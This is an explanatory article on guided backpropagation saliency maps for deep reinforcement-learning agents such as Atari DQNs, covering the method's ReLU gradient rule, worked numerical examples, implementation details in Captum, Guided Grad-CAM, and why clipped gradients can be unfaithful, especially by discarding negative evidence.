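# Guided Backpropagation as a Saliency Method for Reinforcement-Learning Agents: How It Works and Where It Stops Being Faithful

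## Deep reinforcement-learning agents and saliency maps

Guided backpropagation produces a saliency map, a picture of the input pixels that seem to matter to a neural network. It calculates gradients backwards from one of the network's outputs to the pixels as usual, but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU (the activation function max(0, x)). Springenberg and colleagues devised the technique for image classifiers, and researchers later applied it to agents that play video games from the screen. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting maps reflect what the agent has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones and concluded that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, much as an edge detector would, instead of showing what the network has learned. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful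 in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) replied that this criticism is not accurate for deep reinforcement learning, where guided backpropagation gave them the best and most stable maps of the methods they compared.

### The network of an Atari agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, receives rewards from its environment, and learns a policy, which is a rule that maps its observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy or the estimates it is based on. Most experiments with saliency maps for these agents use Atari 2600 games, as Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

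The Atari console draws colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. The usual preprocessing converts them to greyscale, shrinks them to 84 by 84 and stacks the four most recent. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) calls this preprocessing canonical. The stack matters because a single frame of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

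The standard network for this input is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) uses the same network and lists its layers. The first three layers are convolutional. Each slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture in steps of a fixed length, called the stride.

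| Layer | Filters or units | Stride | Size of output | ReLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8×8 | 4 | 20×20×32 | yes |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4×4 | 2 | 9×9×64 | yes |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3×3 | 1 | 7×7×64 | yes |
| Fully connected | 512 units | – | 512 | yes |
| Output | one unit per action | – | 3 to 18 numbers | no |

The filter sizes and strides determine the output sizes. An 8×8 filter that moves four pixels at a time fits in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions along each side, and the same formula gives 9 and 7 for the next two layers. Each unit in the third convolutional layer depends on a 36×36 patch of input pixels. There are four ReLU layers between the pixels and the output, so guided backpropagation can alter the gradient at four points.

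The name DQN also refers to a smaller network from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which has 16 and 32 filters and 256 units. The 2015 version became standard, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it.

The numbers at the output are Q-values. Let the return from time *t* be the sum of all later rewards, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

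$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau-t}r_\tau$$

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of this return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, except for occasional random actions that help it explore.

Some Q-networks split after the convolutions. In the duelling network that Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a value stream estimates V(s), how good the state is whatever the agent does next, and an advantage stream estimates A(s, a), how much each action adds. Each stream has its own layer of 512 units, and the last step combines them:

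$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\Big(A(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}A(s,a')\Big)$$

The subtraction measures each action against the average action. V(s) adds the same amount to every Q-value, so the advantage stream alone determines which Q-value is largest and therefore which action is chosen. The two parts can differ greatly in scale. On the submarine game Seaquest, after training with an improved form of Q-learning, Wang and colleagues measured an average state value of about 15 and an average gap between the best and second-best action of roughly 0.04. A saliency map for a whole Q-value therefore explains a number that mostly reflects how well the game is going, though the two parts need not contribute to its gradients in the same proportion.

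In an actor-critic agent, the actor gives each action a logit, a raw score that a softmax function turns into a probability, and the critic estimates the value of the state. Both usually share one network. The A2C and IMPALA agents in the Atari Model Zoo keep the layers of the 2015 network and add an output for the state value. The actor-critic agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) differs more from the 2015 network. It has four convolutional layers of 32 small filters each, followed by an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. It receives one frame at a time, while the DQN receives four. A finding about saliency maps on one of these architectures may not carry over to another.

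### The gradient map and its relatives

A saliency map is any picture that gives each input pixel a score for its importance to an output. The simplest one, due to Simonyan and colleagues, consists of derivatives. Choose an output *f* of the network, such as the Q-value of one action, and let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel *i*. The gradient map is

$$M_i(s)=\left|\frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

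Papers on agents often use the name Jacobian saliency for a map of the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to each input pixel. The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel while the others stay fixed. If it is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005. Because the absolute value discards the sign, the map does not distinguish pixels that raise the output when brightened from pixels that lower it. One backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all 28,224 numbers in the stack of frames, so the map takes very little compute. In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the derivative predicts the effect exactly as long as the change is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, but the prediction may be wrong for larger changes.

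Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, credit Wang, Schaul and colleagues with extending gradient maps to deep reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' paper on duelling networks computed two maps for the racing game Enduro, one from the value stream and one from the advantage of the best action, and overlaid each on the frame in red. The value map lit up the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was nearly empty when the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was immediately in front. This closely fits the purpose of the two streams, because steering hardly matters on an empty road, while cars on the horizon affect future reward whatever the agent does now. The evidence is thin, however, because the paper shows only two moments from one game, and Wang and colleagues interpreted the maps by eye without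 moving or removing a car to see whether the outputs changed.

Later researchers complained that gradient maps are hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues developed another method because of the maps' "generally poor quality". Rosynski and colleagues tried gradient maps on Breakout and Seaquest and found so much noise mixed in with the important features that they judged the method very poorly suited to debugging agents. There are at least two explanations for the noise. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a gradient can point toward changes to the input that have no physical meaning, such as a scatter of slightly altered pixels that would never appear in a game. Kim and colleagues, whose work Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, suspect that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs because their values are positive, and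 therefore receive gradients despite being irrelevant.

Noise in this sense makes a saliency map harder to read, but the derivatives are correct. If scattered background pixels have large derivatives, the output is sensitive to those pixels. Suppressing these derivatives makes the map clearer but less accurate as a measure of local sensitivity. Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that modify the gradient during the backward pass to produce clearer maps.

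Gradients are only one way to make a saliency map for an agent. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning published up to 2024 and counted 32 works on saliency maps. Fifteen rely on attention mechanisms, modules inside the network that assign weights to parts of the image, and use those weights as the map. Ten perturb the image by blurring or masking parts of it and measure how the agent's output changes. Only seven use gradients, and the survey covers these mainly through Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map by weighting a convolutional layer's feature maps by their average gradients. Attention usually has to be built into the agent before training, while perturbation and gradient methods work on an existing agent. The counts show how often researchers have used each approach, not how accurate it is. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places fully within the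 field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

### Sensitivity, contribution and intervention

People consult saliency maps with different questions in mind, and the answers can diverge even in networks small enough to check by hand.

One can ask what the output is locally sensitive to. The gradient map answers this by definition.

One can also ask how much each pixel contributed to the output, which a gradient map does not measure. For example, a network might take two pixels, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white, and output $f = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$. If the first pixel is black background and the second is part of a white ball, the output is 0.5, and all of it comes from the ball. The gradient map still scores the background pixel six times as high, because the derivatives are 3 for the background and 0.5 for the ball. Methods designed to measure contribution often have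 to satisfy an axiom called completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the outputs for this image and a baseline image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that completeness alone leaves infinitely many solutions, because one prediction has to be divided among as many unknown scores as there are pixels, and that researchers add further axioms to narrow the choice.

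We usually want to know what an agent would do if an object were different or absent. Erasing a ball is a large change, and a derivative can miss its effect completely. For example, suppose the output depends on one pixel's brightness $x$ as $f = x - \max(0,\, x - 0.5)$, which rises until $x = 0.5$ and then stays flat. At full brightness the derivative is zero, so the gradient map leaves the pixel blank, yet painting it black lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. An output can also shift noticeably without changing the agent's behaviour, because the same action still ranks highest.

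Perturbation maps come closer to answering this last question, because they make a finite change to the input and measure the result. However, they change the pixels rather than the state of the game. Atrey and colleagues object that blurring or masking produces frames inconsistent with how the game draws its screen, and that the network's behaviour on such frames may not be well defined. They argue that to find out whether an agent aims at a gap in the bricks, one should move the gap in the game and observe what the agent does. An agent's choices also affect which frames it sees next, unlike an image classifier's labels, and claims drawn from saliency maps are often about strategies that unfold over many frames.

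Guided backpropagation does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Its rule alters the derivatives, so the resulting scores are no longer derivatives. The scores also need not add up to the output, and the calculation does not change any object.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the network's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. If a map for a Breakout agent highlights the ball, it is plausible, because people watch the ball when they play. It is faithful only if the output in question depends on the ball's pixels. But the ball is also a small bright patch on a dark background, so a procedure that merely traced edges would highlight it for any agent, including one that ignored the ball. Looking at the map is therefore not enough to tell whether it is faithful.

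A faithful map may also look wrong. Greydanus and colleagues blurred parts of the screen for an agent that had mastered Pong and found that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended on little besides its own paddle, not even on the ball. The scores measure how much the agent's logits changed when a region was blurred, so the map's odd appearance is not evidence against them. The researchers attributed the result to the deterministic movement of the ball and the opponent, which leaves the agent with little need to check on them in each frame. This conjecture is reasonable, but the map alone does not establish it.

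Researchers have often treated plausible saliency maps as faithful ones. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) presents gradient maps that are bright around a monster in a shooting task and around medical kits in a gathering task, and takes them as a sign that the network "conducts a reasonable learning". The maps are consistent with that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the network were sensitive to any conspicuous object.

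By 2019, Atrey and colleagues had surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, spread over 11 of the papers, that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims went beyond naming the highlighted region and offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Twenty-one of the 46 claims relied on gradient maps, and none of those 21 had such evidence.

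## How guided backpropagation changes the gradient

Guided backpropagation began as a way to picture what single units in an image classifier detect. Classifiers of the time alternated convolutions with max-pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) replaced the pooling layers with convolutions of stride 2 without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one of their networks had an error rate of 9.74% with pooling and 9.08% without it. They then trained a larger network without pooling on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and wanted to see what its units had learned.

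The existing tool for this was the deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus had introduced shortly before. It starts from one active unit in a high layer, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and runs the network in reverse to produce an image the size of the input, which should show the pattern that excites the unit. Max-pooling is not reversible because its output does not include the position of each maximum, so the deconvnet first needs a forward pass to record those positions. These records, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches, tie the reconstruction to a particular input image.

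A network without pooling has no switches to link the deconvnet's output to the image. The deconvnet still gave Springenberg and colleagues clear patterns for the first three layers of their network, but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers. In their explanation, a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a unit in a high layer responds to many different images, so no single picture can represent it. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) similarly argues that without pooling layers, the deconvnet yields average features and not an explanation of an individual image. Guided backpropagation restores the link to the image because its rule also depends on which ReLUs the image has switched on.

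Springenberg and colleagues judged guided backpropagation by eye. For filters in the sixth and ninth convolutional layers, they collected the ten image patches that activated each filter most strongly and made a guided map of each. For the highest layers, they compared guided backpropagation with the gradient map and the deconvnet, after inserting max-pooling into the finished network so that the deconvnet would have switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches. They repeated the comparison on a network that had pooling from the start, because pooling added after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. The guided maps were again cleaner.

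These comparisons show that the pictures are sharp, but they do not measure whether the highlighted pixels drive the network's output. Springenberg and colleagues write that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) made guided maps of two photographs with four classifiers and noticed that the classifiers with lower error rates had more sharply focused maps. But the classifiers also differ in architecture. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributes the sharpness to the clipping at the ReLUs and the local connections of convolutional networks, and argues that the maps partly recover the input image.

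### Three rules for a ReLU

Let *y* be the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass, and let *R* be the gradient that arrives at the ReLU's output on the backward pass. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The three methods send different values on towards the pixels:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{gradient map:}\quad & R\cdot[y>0]\\ \text{deconvnet:}\quad & R\cdot[R>0]\\ \text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & R\cdot[y>0]\cdot[R>0]\end{aligned}$$

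The rule for the gradient map follows from calculus. An active ReLU copies its input, so its derivative is 1. An inactive ReLU still outputs zero after a small change to its input, so its derivative is 0. The deconvnet applies the ReLU function itself to the backward signal, a rule that is not derived from calculus.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) compared the deconvnet with the gradient layer by layer and found that they differ only at ReLUs. Both methods convolve the backward signal with the flipped filter at a convolution and send it to the position of the maximum at a max-pooling layer. Guided backpropagation also changes only how the gradient is computed at ReLUs.

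| ReLU on the forward pass | Incoming gradient | Gradient map | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | positive | passes | passes | passes |
| active | negative | passes | blocked | blocked |
| inactive | positive | blocked | passes | blocked |
| inactive | negative | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Springenberg and colleagues block negative gradients because they want to see what raises the activation of the unit under study, and a negative gradient at a ReLU's output means that more activity there would lower that activation. This restriction is sensible for showing what a unit detects. An agent's Q-value is different, because an approaching enemy that lowers an action's value can matter as much as anything that raises it.

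An appendix to *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proves that guided backpropagation is equivalent to keeping the gradient at each ReLU only if the product of the unit's activation and the gradient is positive. This product is a common first-order estimate of how much the unit contributes to the output. Guided backpropagation therefore discards units that lower the output, then repeats the selection at the next layer using a gradient computed after the negative parts were removed.

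### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an agent with three input pixels, four ReLU units and a Q-value for moving left:

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2) & h_2&=\max(0,\;2x_2-x_1)\\ h_3&=\max(0,\;x_3) & h_4&=\max(0,\;x_1-3x_2)\end{aligned}$$

$$Q_{\text{left}}=h_1-h_2-2h_3+h_4$$

If all three pixels equal 1, the inputs to the ReLUs are 2, 1, 1 and −2. The first three units are active, the fourth is not, and Q_left = 2 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1.

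The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 at Q_left. Each unit receives a value equal to its weight in the output, and the three rules determine which of these values pass further back.

| Unit | Input *y* | Incoming *R* | Gradient map | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation | Weights on (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| h₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 2, 0) |
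| h₃ | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| h₄ | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, −3, 0) |

Multiplying each surviving number by the unit's weights and adding the results gives the scores of the pixels, before anyone takes absolute values:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{gradient map:}\quad & (1,1,0)-(-1,2,0)-2\,(0,0,1)=(2,-1,-2)\\ \text{deconvnet:}\quad & (1,1,0)+(1,-3,0)=(2,-2,0)\\ \text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & (1,1,0)\end{aligned}$$

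The gradient map and the guided map give the second pixel opposite signs, and the gradient's sign is correct. When x₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, h₁ rises to 2.1, h₂ rises to 1.2, and Q_left falls from −1 to −1.1. The true derivative of −1 gives exactly this drop of 0.1. The guided score of +1 has the wrong sign because it covers only the path through h₁ and omits the stronger path through h₂, which lowers the Q-value.

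Guided backpropagation also understates the influence of the other two pixels. Brightening x₁ raises Q_left both by exciting h₁ and by weakening h₂, which was holding Q_left down. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient at h₂, so x₁ scores 1 even though its derivative is 2. The third pixel affects Q_left as strongly as x₁ does, but it scores 0 because its only path runs through a unit with a negative gradient.

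Clipping inside the network changes which paths enter the sum, so it can raise or lower a pixel's score. The guided map, (1, 1, 0), therefore differs at the first two pixels from the gradient map with its negative scores removed, which would be (2, 0, 0).

The example also shows why the deconvnet failed without pooling. Its rule depends only on *R*, which here depends only on the output weights, so the deconvnet map is (2, −2, 0) for every input. The guided map can change with the frame. If x₂ drops to 0.2 while the other pixels stay at 1, h₂ switches off, h₄ switches on, and the guided map becomes (1, 1, 0) + (1, −3, 0) = (2, −2, 0).

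This last map contains a negative score because guided backpropagation removes negative gradients only at ReLUs. The signals that leave h₁ and h₄ are both positive, but they then pass through the first layer's weights, one of which is −3, and there is no ReLU between those weights and the pixels. In a deeper network, negative numbers appear in the same way after every layer of weights, but the next ReLU on the way back removes them, so only those that arise at the first layer reach the map. A negative score at a pixel means that brightening it would, on balance, weaken the first-layer units that the clipped signal reached, but it does not show that the Q-value would fall.

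### Implementation

Implementations of guided backpropagation leave the forward pass unchanged and replace the backward step of each ReLU. MONAI, a medical-imaging library, uses a ReLU whose backward step multiplies the incoming gradient by two masks, one for *y* > 0 and one for *R* > 0. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) shows a version for the iNNvestigate library that applies a ReLU to the backward signal at every layer with a ReLU activation.

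Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, implements guided backpropagation with hooks, which are small functions that run when the backward pass reaches a given part of the network. After the ordinary ReLU step has multiplied the gradient by [*y* > 0], the hook sets negative values to zero. Reversing the order would give the same result, because multiplying by 0 or 1 never turns a negative number into a positive one. Captum uses the same class for the deconvnet, where the hook instead clips the gradient as it was before the ReLU step and passes that on.

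In PyTorch, a programmer can build a ReLU into the network as a module or call the ReLU function directly during the forward pass. Captum attaches its hooks only to modules, and according to its documentation, ReLUs called as functions will not have their gradients replaced properly. Captum still returns a map in these cases. If an agent's code calls every ReLU as a function, the result is an ordinary gradient map, and if the code mixes the two styles, the result mixes guided and ordinary gradients. The small network above can test for this error. With all pixels at 1, a correct implementation returns (1, 1, 0), while one that misses the ReLUs returns (2, −1, −2).

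Researchers also have to decide which ReLUs to clip at. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes two variants, one that changes only the ReLUs in convolutional layers and one that changes all of them. The 2015 DQN has three clipping points under the first variant and four under the second. If the fully connected layer keeps its ordinary gradient, a unit there that lowers the Q-value can still pass a signal down to the convolutional layers, so an exact description of a guided map should name the variant.

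The last step is to turn the signed scores into a picture. As in the gradient map, one can take absolute values, which turns the guided map (2, −2, 0) into (2, 2, 0). For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. An Atari agent's input channels are four successive frames, so taking the maximum across them hides whether a high score belongs to the ball's current position or its position three frames earlier.

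In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) studied a network that answers questions about photographs. They compared the absolute values of its guided backpropagation maps with records of the regions people chose to unblur when answering the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.292 for guided backpropagation and 0.173 for a map made by covering parts of the photograph, while different people's records correlated with each other at 0.623. This is evidence about the maps' plausibility and does not show that they are faithful.

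### Networks with other activation functions

Guided backpropagation is defined only for ReLUs. Many networks use other activation functions, such as tanh, SiLU (the input multiplied by its sigmoid, also known as Swish) and GELU, a similar smooth curve. Judging by its code, Captum uses the ordinary gradients for all of these. If a network contains only such units, Captum returns an ordinary gradient map even when the user calls guided backpropagation.

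In Goyal and colleagues' model, the part that read the question contained no ReLUs, so, as they point out, the scores of the words were true gradients. The part that read the photograph did contain ReLUs, but Goyal and colleagues interpreted the highest scores for both words and pixels as the places where small changes would most affect the model's confidence. This holds for the words but not in general for the pixels, as the blank third pixel in the small network shows. The same issue arises in an agent with an LSTM, such as the one Greydanus and colleagues studied. The LSTM's gates use sigmoid and tanh functions, which the gradient passes through without clipping, so the guided rule can take effect only at ReLUs elsewhere in the network.

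The rule is hard to extend to activation functions other than ReLU. A ReLU's output is never negative, so an active unit with a negative gradient always lowers the result. A tanh unit, however, can output −0.8. If the gradient at that output is −1, the unit contributes about +0.8, and clipping the gradient would remove a unit that supports the result. For tanh, blocking negative gradients is therefore different from blocking negative contributions. SiLU and GELU cause another problem because their curves slope downwards for inputs below about −1.3 and −0.75 respectively. In that range the backward step reverses the gradient's sign, so clipping before the step and clipping after it give different maps.

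Replacing the activation functions with ReLUs changes the network being explained. In a thread on the PyTorch forum, *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a user applied Captum to an image classifier with Swish units and got an uninformative picture. Swapping in ReLUs without retraining produced a black square, and retraining with ReLUs did not help much either. At least part of the problem was the display, because the scores ran from −0.388 to 0.268 and the plotting code was written for values between 0 and 1. After rescaling, the picture looked like other maps of its type. Such rescaling turns zero into a mid-grey, here about 0.59, so a grey area in a guided map can have a score of zero.

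### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM, the method the forum user ran, combines guided backpropagation with a coarser saliency map. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted maps that would distinguish between the objects in a picture, but guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the dog and cat classes on a photograph of both animals.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and uses ordinary gradients. Let $A^k$ be the *k*-th feature map of that layer, with *Z* cells, and let $y^c$ be the score of class or action *c*. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over the cells to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

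$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

In the 2015 DQN, the last convolutional layer has 64 feature maps of 7×7 cells. Grad-CAM therefore produces a grid of 49 scores for a frame of 84×84 pixels, so each cell covers a 12×12-pixel square, which is larger than the ball in Breakout.

Grad-CAM's averaging step can lose information when the network belongs to an agent. Some classifiers average each feature map before the output layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. The DQN has a fully connected layer with separate weights for every cell, which it needs if the ball's position is to influence the action. Suppose one feature map detects the ball, and the gradient of Q_left is +0.4 in a cell on the left, −0.4 in a cell on the right and zero elsewhere. The average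 is zero, so this feature map adds nothing to the Grad-CAM heatmap, although the agent's choice depends on it. Grad-CAM can run on reinforcement-learning networks without changes to the architecture, as Selvaraju and colleagues say, but the heatmap may miss features whose effect depends on where they are.

To obtain Guided Grad-CAM, one enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the input and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided map for the same output:

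$$\text{Guided Grad-CAM}^c=\text{enlarged }L^c\times\text{guided map}^c$$

Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the grid with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. Captum copies the nearest cell by default, which would produce visible blocks on a DQN. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation. The results were similar, but the deconvnet maps had artefacts and were generally noisier.

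Guided Grad-CAM is zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, so Grad-CAM determines which regions can appear, and the guided map supplies the fine detail within them. On the photograph of the dog and the cat, Guided Grad-CAM for the class "tiger cat" shows only the cat, including its stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the stripes as important for predicting that variety of cat. They may be, but the picture is weak evidence for this, because the guided maps for the two classes are nearly identical, so the stripes should appear in the guided map for the dog as well. Grad-CAM provides evidence that the cat's region matters to the cat's score, but multiplying by the guided map adds no comparable evidence about the stripes.

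## Choosing an output to explain, and what the clipping removes

A saliency map explains one number, but an agent's network computes several that could count as the reason for an action. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class. The closest equivalent in a Q-network is the Q-value of the chosen action, which combines how good the situation is with how good the action is in that situation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) observes that researchers who apply saliency maps to such agents often ignore this ambiguity. The choice of output matters even more for guided backpropagation than for ordinary gradients, because the clipping can give two actions the same map.

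### Candidate outputs

| Output | Question that its map addresses |
|---|---|
| Q-value of the chosen action | What affects the return the network expects after this action? |
| State value | What affects how good the situation is, whatever the agent does next? |
| Advantage | What makes this action better or worse than the average action? |
| Gap between two actions | What favours this action over that one? |
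| Logit | What affects the actor's raw score for this action? |
| Probability or log-probability | What makes the actor more or less likely to choose this action? |
| Critic's score for a continuous action | What affects the return the critic expects from this exact movement? |

An action's advantage is defined as its Q-value minus the state value, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. If the policy always takes the best action, the state value equals the best Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero in every frame and its map is blank. Wang and colleagues considered a duelling network that follows this definition by subtracting the largest advantage, but preferred subtracting the mean because it made training more stable. The best action's advantage over the mean is usually positive and varies from frame to frame, so there is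 something for a map to explain.

In an actor-critic agent, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A pixel that raises every logit equally can therefore score highly in the map of one logit without affecting the policy. The log-probability avoids this problem. If $z_a$ is the logit of action *a* and $p_a$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}-\sum_b p_b\,\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i}$$

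and any effect common to all the logits cancels. The derivative of the probability itself is $p_a$ times this expression. Multiplying by a positive number changes no signs, so the guided maps of the probability and the log-probability also differ only in scale and look the same after rescaling. Both maps fade when the actor is nearly certain. With two actions and $p_a = 0.99$, the map of the log-probability is one hundredth as strong as the map of the gap between the logits.

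An agent that steers a car may choose its steering angle from a continuous range. Its critic takes the action as an extra input and returns a single score. To explain that score, we hold the action fixed and run the gradient back to the pixels. If the gradient also runs back through the actor, which computed the action from the same frame, the map mixes the frame's direct effect on the score with its indirect effect through the action. A continuous range also provides no list of alternative actions to compare with, so we have to pick one, such as a slightly smaller steering angle, and explain the difference between the two scores.

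Huber and colleagues measured how much the choice of output matters for perturbation maps. They trained DQN agents on four Atari games, masked whole frames, and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the map is good, the output should recover quickly. On Pac-Man with black masks, a method that covers patches of the frame in black got 3.08 for the Q-value and 1.23 for the advantage. SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action, got 0.83 for the Q-value and 1.70 for the advantage, so the better method depended on the output. None of the SARFA maps they inspected marked the in-game score, which is highly informative about the state value and which every other method regularly highlighted. The results also varied with the type of mask, and both methods did poorly when random noise replaced black.

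A saliency score can also cover all the actions instead of one. The perturbation score that Greydanus and colleagues used sums the squared changes in all the logits, so it measures how much a perturbation disturbs the policy as a whole. When Huber and colleagues made the score depend only on the chosen action, the maps became far more dependent on the learned weights of the output layer.

### Negative evidence

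Let the three-pixel agent from the previous section also have a Q-value for moving right, computed from the same four ReLU units:

$$Q_{\text{left}}=h_1-h_2-2h_3+h_4,\qquad Q_{\text{right}}=h_1-3h_2-2h_3+h_4$$

With all pixels at 1, the units output 2, 1, 1 and 0. Q_left is −1 and Q_right is −3, so the agent moves left. The maps, before anyone takes absolute values, are:

| Output | Value | Gradient map | Guided map |
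|---|---|---|---|
| Q_left | −1 | (2, −1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Q_right | −3 | (4, −5, −2) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Q_left − Q_right | 2 | (−2, 4, 0) | (−2, 4, 0) |
| Q_right − Q_left | −2 | (2, −4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Suppose the third pixel belongs to an enemy. Painting it black raises both Q-values by 2, yet the pixel scores 0 in both guided maps. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) warned in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively, and that Guided Grad-CAM inherits this limitation.

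The enemy lowers the Q-values of left and right equally, so it does not affect the choice between them, and the gradient map of the gap also gives it 0. A saliency of 0 is therefore correct for explaining why the agent preferred left, but it would mislead someone checking whether the agent has learned to recognise a threat, because the enemy does affect each Q-value.

There is experimental evidence that negative contributions occur in trained networks. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set pixels to zero in images of handwritten digits, starting with those that a saliency map scored as most negative, and the target digit's score rose. They did not test guided backpropagation because it only suits ReLU networks. On Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, the signs from the gradient-based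 methods they tested were poor predictors of whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score. Negative scores therefore may not predict large changes correctly, but clipping does not solve this problem because it discards correct negative scores along with incorrect ones.

We can recover part of the lost information by explaining −Q_left, starting the backward pass with −1. The guided map is then (−1, 2, 2), and the enemy is visible. In a network with a single layer of ReLUs, subtracting this map from the guided map of Q_left restores the gradient exactly: (1, 1, 0) − (−1, 2, 2) = (2, −1, −2).

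In deeper networks, the maps for Q and −Q can both omit a path that affects the Q-value. Suppose a pixel excites unit A, unit A suppresses unit B, and unit B lowers the Q-value. Brightening the pixel then raises the Q-value, but guided backpropagation blocks the signal at B when the output is Q and at A when the output is −Q.

### Identical maps for different actions

Brightening x₂ by 0.1 lowers Q_left by 0.1 and Q_right by 0.5, which favours moving left. The guided maps do not show this difference, because the two actions differ only in their weights on h₂ (−1 and −3), and the clipping turns both into 0.

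Guided maps can distinguish two actions only if different units support them or the same units support them in different proportions. If Q_right had a weight of 2 on h₁, its guided map would be (2, 2, 0), which looks the same as (1, 1, 0) after rescaling. Here x₂ has five times as much influence on Q_right as on Q_left, but an observer who sees the same picture for both actions might conclude that the same pixels affect both in the same way. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that guided maps in image networks stay the same even when random weights replace those of the later layers.

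### Comparing actions in ordinary and duelling networks

The gap between the two Q-values is 2h₂. The agent prefers left because h₂ is active and lowers Q_left less than Q_right. If x₂ turns black, h₂ switches off, both Q-values become 0, and the preference disappears.

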